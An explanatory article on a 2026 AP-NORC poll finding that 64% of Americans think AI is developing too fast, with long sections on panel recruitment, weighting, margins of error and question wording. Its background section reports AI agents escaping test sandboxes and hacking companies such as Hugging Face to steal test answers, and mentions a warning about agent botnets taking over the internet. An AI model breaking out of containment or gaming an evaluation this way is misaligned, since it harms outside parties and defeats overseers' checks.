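# The October 2026 AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development

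## The poll and the weeks in which it was taken

The September 2026 AP-NORC poll on artificial intelligence is a national survey of US adults' views on the speed of AI development and the government's role in it. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September and published the results on 8 October. Its main finding was that 64% think AI is developing too fast. Large majorities also wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, while few trusted President Donald Trump or either party on the subject. The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel that NORC recruits by random selection, and the margin of sampling error is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

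The figures below come from the center's release, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and from the Associated Press report of the same day, Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Where the table has words instead of a percentage, they are the AP's.

| Subject | Answers, as shares of US adults |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% |
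| "Extremely" or "very" important for the government | Keeping AI under human control, about 8 in 10; protecting workers, about as many; minimizing environmental harm, most; growing the economy, most; promoting innovation, about half; competing with China, slightly fewer |
| Trump's handling of AI | Approve 31%; disapprove 67% |
| Party trusted to do a better job on AI | Neither 39%; Democrats 23%; Republicans 21%; both equally, nearly 2 in 10 |

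### Who ran the poll and who paid for it

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, founded the AP-NORC center in 2011 and run it jointly. According to NORC (2021), they founded it because newspapers and broadcasters, long dependable sources of survey research, were struggling against digital competitors. NORC says the center has since carried out more than 250 studies. From 2017 to 2024 it also ran AP VoteCast, a large election survey that the AP offered as an alternative to exit polls.

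The center's two parent organizations, the Associated Press and NORC, fund its regular polls. The results documents for September 2025 (AP-NORC, 2025) and July 2026 (AP-NORC, 2026) list both as funders. Some of the center's surveys have an outside sponsor, whose name is printed on the front page. For example, USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data, paid for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August. Labow's release lists no sponsor for the AI poll, so the AP and NORC presumably paid for it themselves, without money from an AI company, campaign or advocacy group.

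Those results documents are toplines, which are a pollster's published lists of exact question wordings with the percentage giving each answer. The first question in the September 2025 topline is whether the country is heading in the right or the wrong direction. According to a note, half the sample got the answer options in reverse order, a precaution against people favoring whichever option comes first. The results were 24% right direction and 75% wrong direction, and earlier readings of the same question are listed underneath, including 37% and 62% in June 2025. Separate columns show the percentages who didn't know and who skipped the question or refused. Those responses, together with rounding, are why the three answers on pace add up to 99% and the two on Trump to 98%.

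### What respondents had been hearing

The interviews came at the end of an unusually busy nine weeks of news about AI. Neither Labow nor Ortutay and Sanders report how much of this news respondents had followed, and one poll can't separate the effect of recent news from opinions people already held. The dates do show which events came before the interviews, which happened during them, and which came too late to affect the answers.

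On 21 July, nine weeks before the first interview, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identified them as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, and Modal Labs. The agents broke in to score higher on a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two OpenAI models, one newly released and one a stronger research system, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's live systems, where the test answers were. Hugging Face detected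 and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reported four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. All of these incidents were public at least two weeks before the interviews began.

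The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure and eight weeks before the interviews. Its signatories work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company, in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

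The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Experts whom Nolan consulted explained that the companies turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so each would want a neutral party to verify that the others were slowing too. Readers who saw only headlines about a "slowdown plan" may well have thought the letter asked for more than it did.

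### The September call for a slowdown

Six and a half weeks later, on Saturday 12 September, the head of one of those companies did ask for a slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published twelve days before the first interview. A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

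Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei argued that a group of more capable agents with the same disregard for instructions could do catastrophic harm. Within 6 to 12 months, Amodei said, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei, who heads a company that sells the technology, presented this forecast as a worry.

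The plan itself had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

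Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Rivals voiced support within hours, in a sequence reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay was published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI and who had stayed out of earlier calls of this kind, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. Altman also said that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

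The industry was not unanimous, though. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported on 16 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, argued that these companies set the pace themselves, so they could slow down without waiting for Washington. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the push for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that shield established firms from competitors) or an election-season maneuver.

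### Trump's refusal

On Sunday 13 September, eleven days before the interviews, Trump was asked at his resort in Ireland whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation, without giving specifics, and attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces". The next day he again dismissed the push for guardrails and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

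Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also cited China. He wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the United States to lose its lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow the pace of development. Neither offered concrete steps. Amodei had partly conceded the point about China in his essay, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over Chinese companies allowed.

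However, Nolan wrote at the end of July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing new models. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Respondents rating Trump's handling of AI could therefore have been thinking of quite different things.

### Data centers and the campaign

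For many people, the nearest part of the AI industry was a data center, a warehouse of computers that trains and runs AI models. Data centers had become an issue in the campaign for the midterm elections of 3 November. Superville and Tang describe local complaints from supporters of both parties about lost farmland, strained water supplies and rising electricity bills. Many communities were trying to block construction. Trump kept supporting data centers while candidates of both parties distanced themselves from them. Barack Obama, at an event in the week before Amodei's essay, urged Democrats to campaign on AI, with plans for safety, children and displaced workers.

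The dispute over data centers began before the interviews and was still going when the AP published the results. Ortutay and Sanders mention data centers' prominent role in major races as background. The last interview took place 36 days before the election. The dispute matters for reading the poll because someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about escaped agents could both have answered "too fast".

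### The five days of interviews

AI stayed in the news throughout the fieldwork. On Tuesday 22 September, two days before the fieldwork started, António Guterres used his final address to the UN General Assembly as secretary-general to urge leaders to put guardrails on AI. Trump was about to host the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for a three-day summit in Washington. Around 26 September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two had agreed on a line of communication about AI safety.

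On that same Saturday, the third of the five interview days, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also compared the fears about AI to global warming and the Russia investigation, which he called hoaxes, and said that a country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival. Only people who answered the poll after he spoke could have heard these remarks, and the published results don't separate responses by day.

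On Tuesday 29 September, a day after the interviews ended, Trump ruled out working with Xi on governing AI, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. Amodei's fuller plan for legislation came in November.

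## How 2,140 interviews stand for all American adults

All 2,140 respondents already belonged to AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel, when the poll began. NORC had picked households at random to invite to the panel, in some cases years ago, and then picked panel members at random for this survey. Most people declined at each stage, and much of the method is an attempt to account for that.

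The response rates and weighting traits below are from the July 2026 poll, as reported in AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). That poll used the same panel and also ran for five days, so September's figures should be similar.

### Recruiting the panel

NORC started building AmeriSpeak in October 2014. Its addresses come mainly from a master list of homes, which NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes. NORC divided the country into 1,917 areas, each a metropolitan area, a county or a group of counties. It took the 38 largest automatically and drew 88 more at random. Within these 126 areas it drew 1,514 neighborhoods, giving those with more homes a higher chance of selection, and listed every home in them. Where the Postal Service's address file was too incomplete, staff listed homes in person.

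The list has almost 3 million households and covers about 97% of the US household population. It happens to include no homes in Alaska, Iowa, North Dakota or Wyoming, so NORC recruits there from the Postal Service file. People whose only address is a P.O. box and residents of some newly built homes cannot be selected.

NORC first sends each selected household a postcard, a recruitment package and two reminders, and calls if it has a matching phone number. About 6% of households join at this stage. NORC then takes roughly one in five of the households that didn't respond, sends them a FedEx package with a larger reward, and sends interviewers to the door. About 28% of those households join.

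Each household in this second group stands for itself and about four others that NORC did not pursue, so it gets about five times the weight. This weighting makes the official recruitment rate much higher than the 6% who join at first. If 28% of the remaining 94% would join after a visit, the total is about 32%, and NORC reports 32.9% for the years with full follow-up. The rate for all years is lower, at 24.9% in July's statement, because NORC did no follow-up in 2019 and made no home visits in 2020.

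A third of the active households joined through the follow-up. NORC found that these people tend to be more conservative, more likely to attend church, less interested in current events and less knowledgeable about science than those who joined at the first invitation. Without them, a poll about AI taken during a run of AI news would be especially likely to be inaccurate. NORC sells access to the panel, so it has an interest in praising its recruitment, but its finding that the easiest people to recruit are unusually engaged fits outside evidence discussed below.

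NORC has recruited more than 85,000 people, and over 70,000 of them remain available. They get an average of two or three survey invitations a month, which means many are practiced respondents.

### From the panel to the interviews

For a typical national survey, NORC sorts panel members into 48 groups by race and ethnicity (three categories), age (four), education (two) and sex (two), then draws people at random within each group. AP-NORC's respondents are invited by email or by a telephone interviewer, can answer in English or Spanish, and receive a small payment.

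In July, 1,112 people answered online and 53 by telephone. The few telephone interviews reach people who can't or won't take surveys online. About 13% of the households NORC has recruited have neither broadband nor dial-up at home, though some use the internet on their phones. Leaving such people out could easily skew a poll on a digital technology.

July's completion rate was 29.7%, meaning that about three in ten of the invited panel members finished the survey. The cumulative response rate is the recruitment rate times the completion rate:

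24.9% × 29.7% = 7.4%

The cumulative rate varies from month to month. Completion was 28.4% in January (AP-NORC, 2026), which works out to a cumulative rate of about 7.1%. AP-NORC reported cumulative rates of 6.6% for May and 8.7% for June. All of these are below the 12% to 18% that NORC calls typical for surveys on its panel. The short interviewing period is probably one reason, since June's poll ran for seven days, the longest of the four, and had the highest rate.

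Even 7.4% is slightly high, because it ignores people who joined the panel and later left. NORC accounted for these departures until 2025, when it stopped doing so to match the rest of the industry, though it argued that the industry standard should change. One of its 2025 surveys of teenagers (NORC, 2025) still used the older method, with a panel retention rate of 78%. Similar retention would bring July's 7.4% down to about 5.8%.

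AP-NORC also removes careless interviews, those in which people skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or gave the same answer all the way down every grid of questions. It removed 83 interviews and kept 1,165 in July, and removed 107 and kept 1,117 in May.

### Weighting

The people who remain still don't match the population, so AP-NORC counts some of them more and others less. Suppose men are 48% of adults but only 40% of a sample. Each man then counts as 48/40, or 1.2 people, and each woman as a bit less than one. When there are several traits, correcting for one can throw off another, so AP-NORC has to adjust for all of them together, which pollsters call raking.

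In July, AP-NORC weighted the sample by age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education, and 2024 presidential vote. The targets came from the Census Bureau's 2026 Current Population Survey and the final election results. AP-NORC matched turnout as well as vote choice. It reports that after weighting, 41% of the July sample had not voted in 2024, 30% had voted for Trump, and 29% had voted for Kamala Harris. If a sample included too many Harris voters, or too many voters overall, weighting would therefore reduce their share to better match the adult population.

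Weighting has a cost. If a few people count for a great deal, the results depend heavily on whoever those few people happen to be. NORC limits this by choosing the weights *w* that minimize

Σ D(*wᵢ*, *dᵢ*) + γ Σ D(*wᵢ*, *w̄*)

among all the weights that match the population targets. D is a measure of distance, *dᵢ* is a person's starting weight, and *w̄* is the average weight. The first sum keeps the weights near their starting values, which reflect each person's chance of selection and the adjustments for nonresponse. The second keeps them near each other. A larger γ makes the weights more equal, at the risk of bringing back some of the bias that the starting weights correct.

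### The margin of sampling error

If NORC had drawn 2,140 adults at random from the whole country and every one of them had answered, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which assumes a result of 50%, where the uncertainty is largest. AP-NORC's published margin is 2.9 points rather than 2.1 because of the design effect, the factor by which sampling and weighting increase the variance of an estimate. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9. Dividing 2,140 by it gives an effective sample of about 1,140, which means the poll is about as precise as a perfect random sample of that size.

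The margin is smaller for results far from 50%. On the same assumptions, it is about 2.8 points for the 64% who said "too fast" and about 1.6 points for the 8% who said "too slow".

A design effect of 1.9 is just within NORC's target of less than 2 and slightly above the roughly 1.7 implied by AP-NORC's May and July margins of error. June's margin implies about 2.5, because AP-NORC deliberately interviewed far more Jewish adults than their share of the population and then weighted them back down. September's sample was nearly twice the size of July's. An extra sample of some group could explain both the larger size and the higher design effect, but Labow mentions none.

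Design effects vary a lot between pollsters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults on a probability-based panel, had a design effect of 1.68. In mid-October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults on another such panel and reported a margin of error of 2 points, including design effects. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin almost as large, so the effective sample was about 2,400. This is twice AP-NORC's effective sample, from only a fifth more interviews.

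The Ipsos poll's smaller margin of error doesn't make it twice as good. Part of AP-NORC's larger margin probably comes from the heavy weights on households that NORC recruited at the door. NORC accepts more random noise to include people whom a cheaper recruitment method would miss. The margin of error accounts for that noise but would not account for the bias from leaving those people out.

### Party subsamples

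The September topline, AP-NORC (2026), lists how many Democrats, Republicans and others took part. Democrats and Republicans include leaners, who call themselves independent but say they lean towards a party. The effective sample sizes in the table follow from the published margins of error, and the last column comes from July's topline.

| Group | Interviews, September | Share of interviews, September | Margin, September | Effective sample, September | July: share of interviews, then after weighting |
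|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1,066 | 50% | ±4.3 | about 520 | 45%, then 37% |
| Republicans | 669 | 31% | ±4.7 | about 435 | 33%, then 36% |
| Independents and others | 405 | 19% | ±6.6 | about 220 | 22%, then 27% |

Half of the September interviews were with Democrats, but that is a raw count of the people AP-NORC interviewed, not an estimate of Democrats' share of the population. Weights determine how much each person contributes to the national figure. In July, the average Democrat counted as about 0.8 of a person and the average independent as about 1.2. After weighting, the two parties had almost equal shares of the sample.

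Even without weighting, the surplus of Democrats would have raised the percentage who said "too fast" by only about two points, if the parties' weighted shares were the same in September as in July. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave that answer. With the July weighted shares, about 61% of everyone else must have said so for the total to be 64%. Using the raw shares instead gives a total of about 66%.

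AP-NORC interviewed about 60% more Democrats than Republicans, but the Democrats' effective sample is only about a fifth larger, so the extra interviews add less precision than one might expect. Figures for independents are the least precise of the three, and the difference between two groups has a larger margin of error than either group's figure alone.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was selected for the sample. It would be the same if the question had been badly worded or if the people who declined to answer held completely different views. The next section covers the wording of the question on pace and the choice of answer options.

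The order of questions can also affect the answers. In AP-NORC's own polls, the share of adults who were extremely or very concerned about being able to afford groceries was 41% in March 2026, 24% in April and 41% again in July. That 17-point drop is several times what sampling error could plausibly produce. Concern about gas, electricity and housing costs also dipped in April. AP-NORC had moved the question in the April survey, and it warns in a footnote to the July topline that this makes it hard to separate an order effect from a real change. Order seems the more likely explanation, because most of the figures then returned to their old levels.

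AP-NORC takes some precautions, such as shuffling the items within a grid so that no item always comes first, but this doesn't remove the influence of earlier questions. September's topline opens with questions about the direction of the country and Trump's performance as president. If the interviews followed that order, respondents had been thinking about national politics before they got to AI.

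### The objection that 93% did not answer

Nonresponse is the most serious of the errors outside the margin, and many people regard a response rate of 7% as reason enough to ignore a poll. The size of the problem depends on two things:

bias = share who did not respond × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

With a 7.4% response rate, the first term is 0.926, so nearly all of any difference between respondents and nonrespondents becomes bias in the result. But if the two groups have the same views, the bias is zero however low the rate. A low rate therefore makes a large error possible, but the objection doesn't establish that there is one.

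By the same formula, the true share saying "too fast" would be as low as 50% only if about 49% of nonrespondents held that view, 15 points fewer than among respondents. That gap would have to remain after AP-NORC had matched the sample on age, sex, race, education, region and past vote. The survey also covered the economy and immigration, and people had joined the panel long before, so strong feelings about AI were probably not a major reason for taking part. But people who trust institutions enough to join a survey panel might also see technology differently.

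The best available evidence on how far such panels go wrong is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, which compared survey results with government figures on 28 subjects, including health, work, family life and voting. In June and July 2021, researchers put the same questions to six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three came from probability-based panels and three from opt-in sources, whose members volunteer to take surveys, often for rewards. Pew weighted all six samples the same way.

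The probability-based panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the three were close together, at 2.3, 2.5 and 3.0. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8. One of the three better panels was Pew's own American Trends Panel, whose cumulative response rate is even lower than AmeriSpeak's: 3% in August 2026, by a count that includes people who left, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). A very low response rate is therefore compatible with fairly accurate results. (Much higher rates are possible, but slow. A separate survey by web, paper and telephone, described in Pew Research Center (2026), got 30% and took from late January to mid-June.)

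This evidence has limits. Pew runs one of the panels it tested and did not name the others, so AmeriSpeak may or may not have been among them. The results are also five years old. Above all, the benchmarks were facts that a government agency can count, and no official figure exists for how many Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* adds that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme could have changed the ranking.

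All three probability-based panels also overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who take part in politics are more willing to take part in surveys. AP-NORC's weighting on the 2024 vote adjusts for turnout directly, but the nonvoters in its sample may still follow the news, and AI, much more closely than typical nonvoters do.

In a sample of 5,000 people, chance alone would cause an average miss of less than one point, so most of the 2.6 points came from something else. About twice the published margin is probably a safer allowance for AP-NORC's 64%, though nobody can calculate it the way they calculate sampling error. That would give a range of roughly 58% to 70%, which is still a clear majority.

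### Opt-in panels

Several other polls on AI use opt-in panels, so comparing the two methods also helps in reading those polls. Good opt-in pollsters adjust for who volunteers. YouGov, for example, selects respondents from its volunteers to resemble US adult citizens, then weights them by age, race, education, past votes, earlier party identification and other traits. In one of its December 2025 polls, the weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.039, so one respondent could count about a hundred times as much as another.

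Pew traced much of the opt-in samples' error to people who barely read the questions. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels. As a result, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. The opt-in samples were least accurate for adults under 30, with an average error of 11.2 points, compared with 3.6 on the probability-based panels.

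This can distort a single finding, as a well-known case shows. In December 2023 The Economist published a YouGov poll that found a startling amount of Holocaust denial among Americans aged 18 to 29. A few months later Pew asked its own panel about Holocaust denial and found very little, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* recounts.

Opt-in samples do better on elections. In Pew's test they were more accurate than the probability-based panels on turnout, and both types came close on how people had voted. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* quotes two task forces of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The first, in 2010, called nonprobability samples "generally less accurate". The second, in 2013, said they had often done well in electoral polling but found the evidence less clear on other subjects. Opinion on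 AI is one of those subjects, and there is no election result to check its polls against.

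## The question about pace, and how wording changes the answer

AP-NORC's 64% comes from a single question. According to Labow, it asked whether AI technology "in the U.S." was developing too fast, too slow or at about the right pace. Ortutay and Sanders don't mention the country in their account. Specifying the country in the question may have changed the result by several points.

Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8% and images and videos at 7%. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face a few months later. More people had probably heard of agents by late September, but many of the 64% were probably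 still thinking of more ordinary kinds of AI.

People can also call the pace too fast without expecting AI to do harm. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. So at least 23% of respondents said "too quickly" but expected a mixed or positive effect or weren't sure. The gap was wider when YouGov (2026) asked about people's own lives around the start of June: 65% said "too quickly" and 35% expected AI to affect them badly. Many people are therefore uneasy about the speed of AI development without expecting AI to be bad for them, though these figures don't show whether they want it slowed down.

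Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That question sounds similar to AP-NORC's, but it measures surprise rather than disapproval, and someone surprised by the pace may still be pleased with it.

### Five readings from 2026

Four pollsters asked directly whether the pace was too fast, and one, YouGov, asked twice in different words. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about the use of AI in the United States and reported rounded results. The exact figures are in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't choose one of the three speeds.

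| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose a speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Use of AI in the US | 59% | 33% | 6% | About 2% | 60% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults, probability-based panel | AI "advancing" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% ("not sure" offered) | 75% |
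| YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Pace at which AI is advancing | 71% | 27% | 2% | None ("don't know" not offered) | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI "advancing" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% ("don't know" offered) | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, probability-based panel | AI technology in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% | 65% |

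Three of the headline figures, 63%, 65% and 64%, are within two points of each other. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the three polls treated undecided people differently. It is not enough to conclude that opinion barely moved between February and September, or that the polls confirm one another.

### What happens to people who aren't sure

Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so even allowing for rounding, no more than 2% or 3% of its respondents gave any other response. That is far too few for a poll that showed "not sure" as a choice, so AP-NORC's undecided respondents almost certainly had to pick a speed or skip the question, and few people skipped it.

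The simplest way to compare the two polls is to drop the undecided from both:

Pew: 63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 63 / 84 = 75%

AP-NORC: 64 / (64 + 27 + 8) = 64 / 99 = 65%

The two results differ by ten points, although their headline figures differ by only one. Sampling error could explain a gap of about 3.4 points between these two samples, so chance can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

This calculation assumes that undecided people, if pressed, would divide in the same way as everyone else. YouGov's two polls provide a rough check. In the poll of 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" with no "don't know" option. Three weeks later it asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and 12% chose "don't know". If opinion stayed the same between the polls, removing that option would move 6 of those 12 points to "too fast",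 5 to "about right" and 1 to "too slow". Undecided people would then be less worried about the pace than everyone else, since half of them would pick "too fast", compared with about three-quarters of the people who volunteered a view.

Dividing Pew's 16% in the same way adds 8 points to its 63%, for a total of 71%. That is probably a better estimate than 75% of what Pew would have found without a "not sure" option, and it is still well above AP-NORC's 64%. But the estimate is shaky. Each YouGov poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true shift could be anywhere from 1 to 11 points, rather than the measured 6, which would put Pew's figure between 64% and 78%. Besides the missing option, the two YouGov polls also differed in that respondents to the later one had just answered a question about whether AI thinks better or worse than humans, which might have affected their answers.

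In the same two polls, the figure fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, slightly more than sampling error would normally produce. A reader who saw only the headlines might have concluded that the public was calming down. But among people who chose a speed, the share rose from 71% to 74%, a change well within the margin of error. YouGov was careful in its write-up to call the earlier question "similar".

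### Answers from people without a settled view

Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly by giving each random half of a sample a different version of the same question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe many such experiments in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When interviewers explicitly asked whether people had an opinion, the share who said they had none typically rose by about 20 percentage points. Pew's 16% and YouGov's 12% are a bit lower, as one would expect, because a "not sure" at the end of a list is a milder prompt.

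Some people will give an opinion on almost anything. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". About a third took a side, but far fewer did when the interviewer first invited them to say they had no opinion. This suggests that offering "not sure" is the more honest method, since it keeps guesses out of the results.

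Jon Krosnick and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). They found that offering a "no opinion" option did not make the remaining answers more reliable, and that it attracted people who were tired, less educated or unwilling to make an effort. Many of these people could have given a meaningful answer if pressed. If that is right, AP-NORC recorded some real opinions that Pew lost by offering "not sure".

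Which of these accounts fits the pace question better depends on how much people know about AI. Unlike the fictitious Public Affairs Act, AI is something nearly everyone has heard of. In Pew's February survey, 48% had heard or read a lot about it, 48% a little, and only 3% nothing. But hearing "a little" about AI does little to prepare someone to judge how fast it should develop. Older research on political opinion suggests how people in this position answer. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) found that, on some issues, many people who were asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 changed sides almost at random. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explained such answers more generously, arguing that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer based on whichever ones came to mind most recently.

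On Zaller's account, a poll taken twelve days after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown would include some "too fast" answers that the same people might not have given in a quieter month, and some answers prompted by Trump's replies about China. Both kinds of answer are sincere, but they are easier to change than long-held convictions. The published results include no follow-up to the pace question about how strongly people feel, so readers can't tell which answers are long-held convictions.

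Offering a middle option also affects the answers. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering one usually raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 points, drawing from both sides in roughly equal proportion, so the balance between the sides changed little. All five polls in the table offered "about right" or something close to it, so the option's presence can't explain the differences between them, but it does matter when comparing them with polls that forced a choice. For example, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development of AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement. A month later, when the same pollster asked about pace and offered a middle answer, a third of voters took it and only 59% said "too quickly". The two questions also had different subjects, so these figures don't show a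 20-point fall in concern.

Wording affects the size of the majority much more than whether there is one. Pew's 63% is a share of all adults, including the undecided, so it would still be a majority if every undecided person had chosen another answer.

### Why more people said "too slow"

AP-NORC found 8% saying "too slow", compared with 1% or 2% in the Pew and YouGov polls. Pushing undecided people into an answer doesn't easily explain the difference, because the YouGov poll without a "don't know" option found only 2%. Sampling error is too small to account for it. The type of panel doesn't explain it either, because Pew's is also probability-based.

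The only other poll in the table with a comparable figure is Fox's, at 6%. Live interviewers reached three-quarters of Fox's respondents by telephone, while AP-NORC's usually answer online, but both polls asked about AI in the United States. Naming a country may well bring other countries to mind, especially China, and someone who worries about the United States falling behind has a reason to say "too slow" or at least "about right". Pew and YouGov asked about AI in general, which doesn't suggest a race between countries.

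Other explanations are possible. Fox asked about the *use* of AI, so some of its 6% may have been thinking of slow adoption by employers or government offices. The September argument over a slowdown could also have moved some of AP-NORC's respondents to "too slow" whatever the wording. The Fox result came eight months before that argument, so the mention of the United States seems the more likely cause, though two polls are not much evidence. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample about AI "in the U.S." and the other half about AI in general.

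If the country makes a difference, Fox's poll is a better comparison for AP-NORC's than Pew's or YouGov's. Among people who chose a speed, the "too fast" share was 60% in January and 65% in September. That would be a modest rise, but it is only about the size of the combined sampling error, and Fox interviewed registered voters while AP-NORC interviewed all adults.

### Whether opinion moved during 2026

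Labow doesn't compare the 64% with any earlier AP-NORC result, so it is best treated as a first measurement. Pew's topline also lists only a February result for its version of the question. No two of the five polls used the same wording, and their results differ by more than opinion usually changes in a few months. If the adjusted figures were read as a trend, "too fast" would have fallen from 71–75% in the winter and spring to 65% in September. It would be surprising if people had become less worried after a summer in which AI agents escaped, and the questions that pollsters did repeat show no sign that they had.

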